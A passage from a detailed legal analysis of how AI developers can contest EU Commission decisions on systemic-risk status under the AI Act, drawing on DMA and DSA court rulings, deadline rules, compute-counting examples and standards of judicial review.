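The ruling is more helpful to a developer whose rebuttal fails. Apple lost mainly because the classification alone did not create any duty. Classification under the AI Act does create duties by itself, so there is a much stronger argument that the courts can review a Commission act that settles it.

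### The AI Act's acts one by one

No EU court has ruled on any of the acts in this table, so the answers are based on analysis of the Treaty and of cases about other laws.

| Act | Does an action look admissible? (analysis) | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Status arising from the compute threshold | No, because there is no act | Submit rebuttal arguments and challenge a rejection |
| Rejection of rebuttal arguments, Article 52(3) | Probably | Sue within the time limit |
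| Designation, Article 52(4) | Yes | Sue within the time limit |
| Refusal to reassess, Article 52(5) | Probably, if the request relied on important new facts | Sue over the refusal, but not to reopen the original designation |
| Entry on the public list, Article 52(6) | Probably not | Challenge the decision behind the entry, or the disclosure of trade secrets |
| Alert from the scientific panel | No | Criticise the alert when challenging the designation |
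| Commission guidelines | No | Dispute the Commission's reading when challenging a decision that applies it |
| Fine | Yes | Sue within the time limit |

When a model's status comes from the compute threshold, the only document may be the developer's own notification, which is not an act of an EU institution. The developer also can no longer bring a direct action against the AI Act itself, because the Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and the deadline passed that October. A developer that wants a judge to examine its status therefore has a reason to submit rebuttal arguments even if it expects them to be rejected, because a rejection may give it an act it can challenge.

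If the Commission does not answer, the developer can sue for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. The developer must first formally call on the Commission to decide. If the Commission has not taken a position within two months, the developer has two more months to sue. The most it can win is a ruling that the Commission should have acted, but the formal request may itself prompt an answer.

Whether a rejection under Article 52(3) is reviewable is less certain. ByteDance did not face this problem because, as Wolters Kluwer explains, the Commission rejects DMA rebuttals in the designation decision itself. Under the AI Act, the Commission could argue that a rejection changes nothing because the model already had systemic-risk status. This would be consistent with its guidelines, which, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), treat a model whose provider fails to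 rebut the presumption as a systemic-risk model from the moment it met the statutory conditions.

The developer has the better argument, though. A rejection ends the procedure through which it could have escaped the extra duties, and EU courts generally let a company challenge a refusal if the act it asked for would itself have been reviewable. An acceptance would clearly have changed the developer's legal position by freeing it from those duties. The Apple judgment also supports the developer. In rejecting a different part of Apple's case, the court pointed out that a gatekeeper can obtain a reviewable decision without first breaking the law, by asking the Commission to examine its compliance measures. The AI Act has no obvious equivalent, so if a rejection were not reviewable, some developers would have to breach their duties and wait for a fine before a judge could review their status.

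A designation under Article 52(4) is clearly open to challenge, and so is the designation of a model that its provider failed to notify. In *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), on Amazon's designation under the DSA, nobody disputed that the decision could be challenged. The dispute about admissibility concerned Amazon's arguments. The Council said that Amazon's application was contradictory and unclear about which provisions it was challenging. The Commission and the consumer organisation BEUC said that Amazon was really challenging the duties of very large platforms, and that these had no direct legal connection with the designation.

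The court rejected both objections. It found the application clear enough to answer, noting that the Council had answered it. The designation decision applied the DSA's criterion of 45 million users, so it would be invalid if that criterion were unlawful. The court left open whether Amazon could separately challenge two duties, or seek annulment only as it concerned those duties, because Amazon's arguments failed anyway. Amazon could sue even though it had conceded to the Commission that it met the user threshold. An AI developer that concedes its compute figure should likewise be able to challenge a designation on other grounds.

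If the Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the developer can challenge that new decision. If the Commission declines to reassess, it may say that it has merely confirmed the original designation, and EU courts do not allow companies to restart an expired time limit by asking for confirmation. They do review a refusal to reconsider when the request relied on new and substantial facts. Article 52(5) requires new reasons, which is close to the same test, so a well-founded request should lead to a reviewable refusal, but the court would examine only what has changed. The DMA is more generous because it lets the Commission reconsider a designation at any time, including where the original decision relied on incorrect information.

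No duty under the AI Act depends on the public list, whereas under the DMA a gatekeeper's duties apply to the services that the Commission lists in the designation decision. A developer could still lose customers because of an entry on the public list, especially if the Commission had never issued a decision about the model, but commercial harm is not a legal effect. A decision to publish information that the developer considers a trade secret is different, because the Court of Justice held in *AKZO Chemie* in 1986 that a company can challenge a Commission decision to disclose its confidential documents.

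An alert from the scientific panel is a preparatory step towards a possible decision. In *ABLV Bank* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a Latvian bank could not separately challenge a comparable step, the European Central Bank's assessment that it was failing, because the assessment did not bind the board that decides what happens to failing banks. A developer can still raise errors in an alert once the Commission has relied on it to designate a model.

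Guidelines also cannot be challenged in an annulment action. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describes the Commission's guidance as "not legally binding", although it will guide enforcement. The guidance can still help a developer, because the Commission must have good reasons for departing from it in an individual case. A company can clearly challenge a fine.

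### Standing for developers and companies that modify models

Under the Treaty, a company has standing to challenge three kinds of act: a decision addressed to it, an act that concerns it directly and individually, and a "regulatory act" (a general measure that is not legislation) that concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. Lexxion's *What Competitors Must Show* sets out these rules in connection with state aid.

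The provider named in a designation has standing as its addressee, wherever it is based. Apple, for example, sued from California. Other developers may be able to rely on the third route if the Commission lowers the compute threshold by delegated act. Such an act would give more models systemic-risk status without further decisions, so their providers would probably not need to show that it concerned them individually.

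A company that modifies someone else's model is in a weaker position unless the modification is extensive. The Commission's guidelines give only indicative criteria for when a modified model counts as new, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. The main one is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company above that threshold becomes the provider of its own model and can contest any decision the Commission addresses to it.

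Most companies that fine-tune a model stay far below that threshold. If the Commission designates the original model, they may face higher prices or stricter terms of use, but those changes come from the original developer's choices. The designation itself imposes no duty on these companies, so it probably does not concern them directly.

The hardest case is a company that has made a large modification to a model which the Commission then designates. The company might become the provider of a systemic-risk model as a result, which would help it show direct concern. It would also have to show individual concern, which under the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963 means that the decision affects it because of attributes or circumstances that distinguish it from everyone else, just as an addressee is distinguished. It might succeed if it were the only company to have modified the model on that scale.

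### Competitors and the Opera case

Opera's action over Microsoft's Edge browser is the main precedent for competitors. On 12 February 2024 the Commission decided not to designate Edge. Designation would have required Microsoft to show Edge users a list of the main browsers and ask them to choose a default. Opera sued on 11 July, according to the notice on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's database of legal texts.

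The Commission's first defence was that the decision did not concern Opera individually. LexisNexis' *Opera v Commission at the EU General Court* (2025) reports that this question took up much of the hearing in October 2025, because the DMA gives third parties no formal standing even though the Commission depends heavily on their information. The Commission described Opera as a reluctant participant that had answered its questions late and incompletely, and had not said at the time that Edge was an important gateway.

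On 2 September 2026, the General Court held that Opera had standing but dismissed its entire action, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Digital Markets Act* (2026). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, gives the reasons in more detail. The judges agreed that Opera's answers were thin but considered them sufficient, because a third party can take part in such an investigation only if the Commission approaches it. The decision was also likely to harm Opera's market position substantially. Opera had only slightly fewer page views than Edge, so a choice screen would have introduced it to about as many users as it already had. The decision concerned Opera directly because it took effect without further measures.

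Microsoft, which had joined the case to support the Commission, argued that a choice screen would mainly benefit Google, since a user who chose a browser such as Opera would get Google Search by default. The court took this as an acknowledgement that Opera might have appeared on the screen, which helped Opera's case.

On the merits, the court allowed the Commission to compare Edge's usage with that of other browsers and to give that comparison more weight than Edge's high absolute number of users. Edge also depends on Blink, the software that renders web pages in Google's Chrome and several other browsers, which limits Microsoft's control over Edge. Microsoft pre-installs Edge on Windows and promotes it there, but Edge accounted for only 20–30% of browsing time on Windows computers, against 50–60% for Chrome. Opera wanted the Commission to apply a list of further factors, such as network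 effects and switching costs. The court held that this list applies to companies below the DMA's thresholds, not to rebuttals by companies above them.

The court accepted that the Commission must investigate diligently and cannot rely only on what the notifying company submits. That principle comes from the general right to good administration, so a developer can invoke it if the Commission ignores available evidence about a model. The ruling on comparisons also supports a rebuttal based on comparing a model with its strongest rivals.

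A competitor would find it harder to rely on the Opera judgment under the AI Act. Opera lost access to a specific opportunity that the DMA creates for competing browsers, whereas model evaluations and incident reports protect the public and give competitors no comparable benefit. If the Commission accepted a rival's rebuttal, the competitor could still argue that the rival now avoided costs that the competitor had to bear. If a competitor wanted the Commission to designate another model and the Commission did nothing, there would be no decision to annul, and under Article 52(4) the Commission "may" designate a model.

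### Civil-society groups

A group that campaigns on AI safety or consumer rights would probably lack standing to demand that the Commission designate a model. EU courts usually allow an association to sue only if its members could sue, if the law gives it a role in the procedure, or if the act affects its own interests as an organisation. Concern for the public interest is not enough, even when the group has relevant expertise.

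EU law also lets environmental groups ask the Commission for an "internal review" of certain acts and then sue over its reply. Global Legal Action Network and CAN-Europe were able to bring such an action over greenhouse gas allocations, though the General Court ruled against them on the same day that Opera lost (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The AI Act contains no similar procedure for contesting a decision about a model's status.

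### Intervention in someone else's case

Groups and companies without standing can often still intervene in an existing case to support one side. Member states and EU institutions may do so without showing an interest in the result, but anyone else must show one and generally has six weeks to apply after the Official Journal publishes notice of the action.

Many parties intervened in the earlier designation cases. In Amazon's case, the German e-commerce association bevh supported Amazon, while the European Parliament, the Council and BEUC supported the Commission. BEUC (2025) said it joined to defend the views of European consumers. In Zalando's DSA case, bevh supported Zalando, and eucrim's *Case T-348/23* lists Parliament, the Council and the European Information Society Institute as supporting the Commission. In Apple's main case, France, Parliament, the Council, the Free Software Foundation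 Europe and the Coalition for App Fairness opposed Apple. Germany supported the Commission in one of the actions over iMessage.

An AI developer can therefore expect opponents other than the Commission. Safety organisations might defend a designation, as might businesses that build on the model and want its developer to test it more thoroughly. Trade associations or other developers might support the challenge. An intervener can add arguments, but it must support the result that one of the main parties wants and cannot change what the case is about.

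Interveners normally receive the written pleadings, so the developer needs to ask the court to keep sensitive passages confidential, such as details of training methods or dangerous capabilities. A developer that loses may also have to pay some of the interveners' costs. The court ordered Apple to pay the costs of the Coalition for App Fairness, and it ordered Opera to pay Microsoft's. States and EU institutions that intervene always bear their own costs.

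### Calculating the deadline

An action for annulment must reach the General Court within two months, plus a fixed ten days "on account of distance", which every applicant gets wherever it is based. For the addressee, the period runs from the day it is notified of the decision, but that day does not count.

If the Commission notifies a developer of a designation on 31 August 2026, the two months end on 31 October, and the ten additional days bring the deadline to the end of 10 November, Luxembourg time. A weekend or public holiday extends the period only if the final day falls on it. The final day here is a Tuesday, so it doesn't matter that 31 October is a Saturday. If the last month has no matching date, the two months end on its last day. For a decision notified on 31 December 2026, they would therefore end on 28 February 2027, and the deadline would be 10 March.

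For third parties, the period instead runs from publication of the decision or, if it is not published, from the day they learn of it. This is how Opera could sue five months after the Edge decision. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models but not the designation decisions, so a third party may find it difficult to establish when its period began.

Courts apply these limits strictly and check them even if the Commission raises no objection. Only exceptional circumstances, such as an unforeseeable event outside the applicant's control, excuse a late action. Talks with the AI Office do not suspend the deadline, and a letter that merely repeats an earlier decision does not start a new one. A developer also cannot wait for the reassessment procedure before suing, because that procedure opens only after six months.

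The application must contain the developer's main arguments, since the court normally refuses new ones later. Opera first questioned the reliability of the Commission's browser statistics when it replied to Microsoft's intervention, and the court held that this was too late. In a dispute about a model's capabilities, the developer therefore has about ten weeks to find both the Commission's legal errors and the weaknesses in its evidence.

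### Missing the deadline

A developer that misses the deadline generally cannot dispute the designation later, even if the Commission fines it for breaching the resulting duties. The best-known authority is *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf*, a 1994 Court of Justice judgment. The Commission had ruled that a German textile company's state aid was incompatible with EU law. The German authorities told the company about the decision and its right to challenge it, but the company did not sue. When Germany later moved to recover the aid, the company argued in a national court that the Commission's decision was invalid. The Court held that the company could no longer do so, because it could without doubt have challenged the decision in time. Otherwise, companies could avoid the deadline by waiting to challenge a decision until someone enforced it against them.

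A developer that missed the deadline for challenging its designation would also have to accept it as valid when challenging a fine directly in the EU courts. Article 277 TFEU allows a party to contest an act after the normal deadline, but, as the EU's General Court noted in Amazon's case, it applies to acts "of general application", and the designation of one model is an individual decision. The developer could still deny that it had breached its duties or argue that the fine was too high.

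If the model's status instead came directly from the compute threshold, there is no earlier decision that the developer should have challenged, so it can argue when challenging a fine that its model never met the legal conditions. It might still struggle to prove this, particularly if it stated the opposite in its own notification. The Commission would probably also rely on the ByteDance ruling and object that the developer should have submitted its evidence with the notification.

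A company that modified the model may also avoid the *TWD* rule, which applies only to those whose right to sue was beyond doubt. A developer that does not sue over a rejection under Article 52(3) could make the same argument, since no court has yet decided whether a rejection is reviewable. But relying on that uncertainty would be risky, because the developer may have lost its only chance to challenge the rejection if the court later decides that it was clearly reviewable. If the developer instead sues in time and the court finds the action inadmissible, it will have to pay the costs of the case but should remain free to dispute the model's status later.

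## Disputes over what is designated and how it is measured

Several companies that sued over designations accepted the legal threshold but argued that the Commission had misjudged what their service included or had counted the wrong people. AI developers are likely to have similar disputes about whether a new version is a new model and which computation counts as part of its training.

### Zalando's 83 million visitors

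Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also lets other sellers use its site through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme makes it an online platform under the DSA, because only that part of the business displays information provided by others. In early 2023 the company reported about 83.3 million monthly users, according to Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025). It argued that only about 30 million of them counted, which would have put it well below the 45 million threshold. The Commission counted them all and designated Zalando in April 2023.

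The General Court dismissed Zalando's action on 3 September 2025, in the first judgment on a DSA designation. The judges agreed that Zalando's own sales fell outside the definition of a platform, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). They disagreed with Zalando about whom to count, because the DSA's "active recipients" include people merely exposed to information on the platform, even if they don't click on or buy anything. Zalando had estimated its 30 million from the value of the partners' sales, which is a poor guide to exposure because someone who looks at a partner's coat without buying it is an active recipient but adds nothing to sales.

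For some products that both Zalando and its partners sold, the shop showed a single page with the same text and pictures, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or other details. Since Zalando could not identify which visitors had seen partners' information, the court allowed the Commission to treat all visitors as exposed to it.

Zalando could have counted fewer people if it had found a reliable way to do so. The law firm commentary *Zalando v Commission* (A&L Goodbody, 2025) explains that the DSA lets providers choose their method but requires them to avoid underestimating their users. *Presumption of exposure to third-party content* (Gouache Avocats) describes the result as a partial reversal of the burden of proof. That description is fair, but the Commission already had a total from Zalando, and the way the shop mixed its products made it likely that most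 visitors had seen a partner's offer. Zalando only had to prove how to divide the total. The presumption would be harder to defend against a company whose partners sold from a clearly separate part of its site.

The law firm Slaughter and May expects the ruling to affect other mixed services, such as streaming platforms that offer licensed music alongside user uploads. The ruling is not final. Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Zalando to argue EU court used 'flawed definition' in DSA ruling* that the company was expected to challenge both the definition of a user and the approach to the burden of proof. No judgment on the appeal was known by early December 2026.

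### Messenger and the App Store

Meta's case concerned Facebook and Messenger, which have many of the same users. The Commission had designated Facebook as a social network and Messenger as a separate messaging service, while Meta argued that Messenger was simply Facebook's chat function. The distinction matters because the DMA requires designated messaging services to work with rival ones.

On 3 June 2026 the General Court upheld the designation of Messenger, although it annulled the part of the decision on Facebook's Marketplace because the Commission had disregarded recent changes and given inadequate reasons. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta's data showed that everyone who communicated on Messenger had a Facebook account, and that 80–100% of Messenger's monthly users in 2022 also used other parts of Facebook. The judges attributed this overlap to Meta's decision to require a Facebook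 account. They gave more weight to the separate Messenger apps, through which most people reached the service, and to people's ability to use Messenger even after deactivating Facebook. Meta also offered businesses tools designed for Messenger. The DMA's annex on counting users supported the view that Messenger was a separate service, since it treats services in different categories as distinct even when a company integrates them.

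The Court of Justice of the European Union explains that the Commission did not have to exclude people who also used Facebook from Messenger's user count. The same person can therefore count once for each of a company's services.

Two of Meta's other figures failed because of the method or data behind them. Meta said that Messenger carried only 0–5% of communications between businesses and consumers in the European Economic Area, but it had borrowed the method from competition law without explaining why it suited the DMA. It also said that 73% of people used more than one messaging service, but the figure covered only Germany in 2021. An AI developer would be open to the same criticism if it relied on a benchmark designed for another purpose, or on tests in a single language.

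Apple made the opposite complaint, having told the Commission that it ran five App Stores, one for each type of device, and that only the iPhone's store met the thresholds. On 8 July 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's view that the five stores were one service because they all connected app developers with users, as Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports. Under the DMA's annex, services in the same category are distinct if end users or businesses use them for different purposes, and selling apps for a different device did not count as a different purpose.

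Meta argued that the products in dispute were a single service, Apple argued that its own were several, and both companies lost. In both cases the judges applied the DMA's categories and looked at how people used the products, giving little weight to how the company had organised them.

### The supervisory-fee judgments

The Commission can also lose a case because it adopted a sensible counting method in the wrong legal form. Companies with very large platforms or search engines pay an annual fee towards the cost of supervising them, and each company's share depends partly on its user numbers. For the 2023 fees, the Commission used data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, instead of the companies' own figures, which they had calculated in different ways and sometimes kept confidential. It applied a common method that it attached to each fee decision, and TikTok and Meta both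 sued.

On 10 September 2025, a week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court annulled both companies' fee decisions. In TikTok's case, it accepted that the Commission had good reason to use a common method, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, and that the Commission was free to take its data from outside sources. But the Commission had put the method in individual decisions when the DSA required a delegated act. The Commission must consult national experts before adopting a delegated act, and Parliament and the Council can then object to it. The Commission could not avoid those checks by attaching the same document to every decision.

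The Commission argued that the document merely explained its calculations. The judges disagreed because the document set out a detailed, general method intended for every company. The Commission also said it would have to keep updating a delegated act as estimation techniques changed. That argument contradicted the DSA's preamble, which gives market and technical developments as the reason for allowing delegated acts on this subject.

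The judges added that the number of active recipients must mean the same thing throughout the DSA, whether the Commission is designating a platform or calculating a fee. DSA Observatory's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* (2026) therefore interprets the fee judgments and Zalando together as requiring a single concept of active recipients and a single method for counting them.

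The judgments are hard to reconcile on the need for a delegated act. Zalando complained that the Commission had never adopted one on counting users, and the court held that the DSA was clear enough without it. The best explanation is that, under the DSA, the Commission "may" adopt a delegated act on counting users for designations but "shall" adopt one on the detailed method for fees. The Commission can therefore designate a platform by applying the statutory definition to the facts, but it probably has to follow the proper procedure if it wants to set a general counting method.

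Article 53(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate certain figures in a model's technical documentation, including its training compute. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers set out a method for counting compute, but they are not binding. An AI developer could object if the Commission treated this method as mandatory and rejected a reasonable count only because it used a different one. The Commission could avoid this objection by justifying its count on the facts of the particular model.

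### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million average monthly search users in the EU. The Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the companies' counting methods, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The count has since risen to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. OpenAI would gain little by disputing the count, which is more than three times the threshold. The gaming platform Roblox, designated on the same day, declared 46.6 million users, which is close enough to the threshold that a slightly different method could have changed the outcome.

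The more difficult question is which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it qualifies as an online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that search users are only part of ChatGPT's audience and that the decision does not appear to separate its functions. It compares the decision to the designation of Snapchat, which was based on its social network, not its messaging service. The Commission took a similar approach to WhatsApp in January 2026, when it relied on the 51.7 million users of WhatsApp's Channels feature.

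Commentators differ on what this means for ordinary conversations. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) concludes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation leaves these conversations largely outside the DSA. A request for the names of candidates in a local election should be covered, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could still qualify as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess together with those of search.

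No lawsuit by OpenAI over the designation is publicly known. If the Commission notified OpenAI on the day of the announcement, the time limit for suing expired on 10 November 2026. An action filed shortly before then might not be public yet, because the Official Journal usually publishes notices of new cases some weeks later. OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT is not a search engine at all, since its transparency reports have treated it as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines since 2024. It could more easily dispute which functions the designation covers. Because OpenAI had reported its search users separately, the Commission did not need a presumption like the one it used against Zalando.

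### What counts as one AI model

The AI Act classifies models, but most customers know only the products built on them. A chatbot may pass requests to several models, and many products with different names may use the same model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which suggests that branding should not determine what counts as a separate model.

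Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage at which it learns from a huge body of data. Any later development by the same provider or on its behalf, even after release, belongs to the same model. An update with a new version number is therefore still the same model unless it comes from a new large pre-training run.

This technical test can give different results from the DMA's focus on purpose. Two generations of a chatbot from separate pre-training runs are two models, even if people use them for the same tasks. Chat and coding versions fine-tuned from the same base are one model, even if they have different customers. The Messenger and App Store rulings therefore offer little direct help in deciding what counts as a separate model, but they suggest that the courts will give little weight to a developer's own product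 structure.

A developer could challenge the guidelines' approach with Recital 97 of the Act, which says that models may be modified or fine-tuned "into new models". It could argue that a version with substantial extra training is a new model even if the original developer made it. The Commission could reply that the recital mainly concerns other companies that modify a model, and that a developer could otherwise reset its compute count with each release. The second argument is strong because the Act's threshold refers to the cumulative compute used in training.

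Whether successive versions count as one model affects how long a designation lasts. If they do, the Commission does not need a new decision for each release, and the developer cannot escape the designation by renaming the model. But an accepted rebuttal may not last as long, because evidence that an early version posed no systemic risk is of little use in assessing a much more capable successor. Both sides would benefit from a decision that identifies the pre-training run and the versions the Commission examined.

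It is less clear how to treat distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student trained from scratch has its own pre-training run and looks like a new model. If the developer instead removes parts of the teacher and trains what remains, the result is closer to another version of the teacher. Customers might not notice this difference, but it matters because the guidelines focus on the pre-training run.

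Model boundaries also affect the user numbers the Commission considers under Annex XIII. The presumption based on 10,000 business users requires only that they have access, so a business with access to three models would presumably count for each of them, much as a person can count for both Facebook and Messenger. The Annex has no method for counting end-users when a chatbot switches between models automatically. A developer that cannot tell which users reached which model would have a problem similar to Zalando's.

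### Which computing work counts

The estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens covers the two main parts of training. For each token, a model uses roughly two operations per parameter to produce an output and four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the calculation is

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations.

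If a developer initially trains a model with 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, the total is 10% below the threshold of 10^25. If later training adds another 20%, the presumption applies only if that training counts toward the total, bringing it to 1.08 × 10^25.

Suppose the extra 20% consists of generating synthetic data and then fine-tuning the model on the best of it. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, because it does not update the parameters. The developer generates 6 trillion tokens and discards all but 1 trillion.

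| Work | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 15 × 10^12 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating 6 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on the 1 trillion tokens kept | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 10.8 × 10^24 |

If the developer counts only the generation of the data it kept, that step falls to 0.2 × 10^24 operations and the total to 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Recital 111 suggests that this count would be too low, because the recital includes work intended to improve the model before deployment. Producing many examples and discarding the weak ones is a way of obtaining better training data, so generating the discarded examples probably counts. The case is weaker for including an abandoned training run that contributed nothing to the final model, or tests that only measured what the model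 could do.

A developer might also rely on the words "before deployment" to argue that training after the first release does not count towards the threshold. The Commission would probably still include that training, because each improved version is also deployed and the guidelines treat later development as part of the same model.

Distillation can make the total compute much larger than the student's size suggests. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters, all active for every token, generates 10 trillion tokens to train a student with 8 billion parameters. Training the student takes about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 5% of the threshold, but generating the data takes about 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. If all of that counts, the developer has to notify the Commission about a small model that may be far from the frontier, though it would have a good basis for a rebuttal. The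 teacher's original training probably does not count, since Recital 111 refers to generating synthetic data and not to training the model that generates it.

The estimates are also uncertain. The guidelines let a provider estimate compute either from the model's design, as above, or from the hardware used, as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For an estimate of 9 × 10^24, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which includes the threshold. If the true figure was above the threshold, the presumption would still apply despite an honest estimate below it, because the Act refers to the compute actually used. The honest estimate should still help the provider contest a fine for failing to notify, because such a fine requires intent or negligence.

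### When another company modifies the model

The guidelines' main threshold for modified models, a third of the original training compute, is high. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 3 × 10^24. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to exceed the threshold.

If a company modifying a model cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original, the guidelines use a fixed figure instead. For a systemic-risk model, that figure is 10^25 operations, so the company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

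Under this rule, a model's status can depend on who carried out the later training. In the example above, the original developer crosses the threshold by adding 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If an independent company does the same work on the finished model, it uses less than a third of the original compute, so it does not become a provider under the guidelines, and the original developer's model remains at 9 × 10^24. The resulting model might be identical to the one in the first case, but no company would have to notify the Commission about it.

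A developer could not exploit this just by hiring a contractor, because work done on its behalf counts as its own. The Commission could also respond to a real gap by designating a model under Annex XIII, or by departing from the one-third criterion, which is only indicative. The company could object that it had relied on the published guidelines, and the Commission would then need good reasons for treating it differently, such as evidence that a small amount of training had greatly increased the model's capabilities.

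If the independent company instead adds 3.5 × 10^24 operations, it becomes the provider of a model with a cumulative total of 1.25 × 10^25. The presumption then probably applies to the company, even though it performed only 28% of the computation. To check whether the presumption applies, the company needs to know how much compute was used to train the original model, which may be known only to the original developer.

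### Who bears the cost of poor records

If the Commission designates a model without a notification from its provider, it must show that the model meets the legal conditions. It can do so without complete training logs. For a designation under Annex XIII, it can infer compute from indirect evidence, and it can demand information from the developer.

Whether a hardware-based estimate puts a model above the threshold can depend on the developer's records. Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If the chips average 40% of their maximum speed, the run takes about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. At 35%, it takes about 9.1 × 10^24 and stays below the threshold. Someone outside the company could estimate the number of chips and the dates of the run, but usually only the developer can document how efficiently the chips ran.

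The Zalando ruling would help the Commission most if the Commission had a reliable total for the operations used and the developer could not break it down. For example, a developer might admit that a project used 1.3 × 10^25 operations but say that a third of them went on unrelated experiments. If it had no records to support that division, the Commission could argue that the whole amount should count, just as all of Zalando's visitors did. It could also argue that a company should not benefit from failing to record information that only it could collect.

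The developer could answer that the comparison exaggerates what is known. Zalando's visitors all used a shop that mixed both kinds of product, so most of them were likely exposed. Experiments are a normal part of AI development, so it would be unrealistic to assume that every operation on a project contributed to one model. A court might therefore expect the Commission to reasonably estimate the experiments' share before relying on a presumption. If the Commission had no reliable total, the Zalando ruling would not help it.

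A developer near the threshold should record compute separately for each run and note at the time what the run was for. It should also log how much synthetic data it generated, including data it discarded, and ask outside suppliers for the same information. The figures need to match its technical documentation, since the Commission would quickly notice a higher figure given elsewhere. Supplying incorrect information in response to a formal request can lead to a separate fine.

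## How closely EU judges review a technical assessment

A developer that argues the Commission has overrated its model is asking judges to review a technical finding. EU judges will do so only within limits, which they have set mainly in cases about chemicals, mergers and banks.

### Law, facts and complex assessments

EU judges decide for themselves what a law means, and they check whether the authority got its facts right and followed the required procedure. They are more restrained when reviewing a complex technical or economic assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the usual test in *ECB v Credit lyonnais* (2023). Judges must not substitute their own assessment for the authority's, and may ask only whether the decision rests on materially incorrect facts or contains a manifest error of assessment or a misuse of powers. An authority misuses its powers when it uses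 them for a purpose they were not given for, which companies rarely prove.

Since *AIUFFASS*, a 1996 state aid case, the General Court has tested for manifest error by asking whether the company's evidence makes the authority's assessment implausible. The error does not have to be obvious at first glance, and proving it can take a good deal of technical argument. Showing that another competent expert would have disagreed is not enough.

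The number of chips in a data centre is a fact, and whether one model matches another is largely an assessment, but many findings fall between the two. In its ruling on coal-tar pitch, the General Court of the European Union (2015) noted that an authority's discretion also covers, "to some extent", the finding of the basic facts.

An authority can have this discretion even where the law gives it no choice about the result. In the coal-tar case, the Commission argued that it had applied a fixed formula and had no discretion. The Court of Justice held that the Commission had broad discretion, because classifying chemicals involves complex science. The courts would probably treat a finding that a model has high-impact capabilities the same way, although the AI Act makes those capabilities a legal condition.

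### Evidence that can support the conclusion

Limited review has placed some constraint on the Commission since *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P), a merger case. According to LawFuel, Tetra Laval was the world leader in cartons for liquid food, and Sidel, a French company, led the market in machines for making PET plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger in October 2001 because it predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to push its customers towards Sidel's machines and so come to dominate that market too.

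The prediction depended partly on how quickly drinks producers would switch from cartons to plastic. The Court of First Instance, as the General Court was then called, found the forecast for milk unconvincing. Only one of the three independent reports the Commission had cited covered PET packaging for milk, and it forecast little growth. The court annulled the prohibition in 2002. The Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had demanded too much proof and substituted their own view for the Commission's. It lost on 15 February 2005 (Agence Europe's *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance ruling* (2005)).

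The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has a margin of discretion in economic matters, but held that judges must still review how the Commission interprets economic information. They must establish whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant to a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions the Commission drew from it. The Court considered this review even more necessary for a prediction, where the chain of cause and effect is hard to establish. A commentary published by Mondaq concluded from this that the Commission must also consider mitigating factors when it makes predictions.

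These conditions now apply well beyond mergers, and the Court repeated them in *Crédit lyonnais*. The last condition is the most useful to a company and the hardest to limit, because a judge who asks whether evidence can support a conclusion is close to asking whether the conclusion is right.

### The duty to examine a case carefully

Judges can also annul a technical decision because of how the authority prepared it, without settling the technical question. The leading case is *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a dispute about customs duty on an electron microscope.

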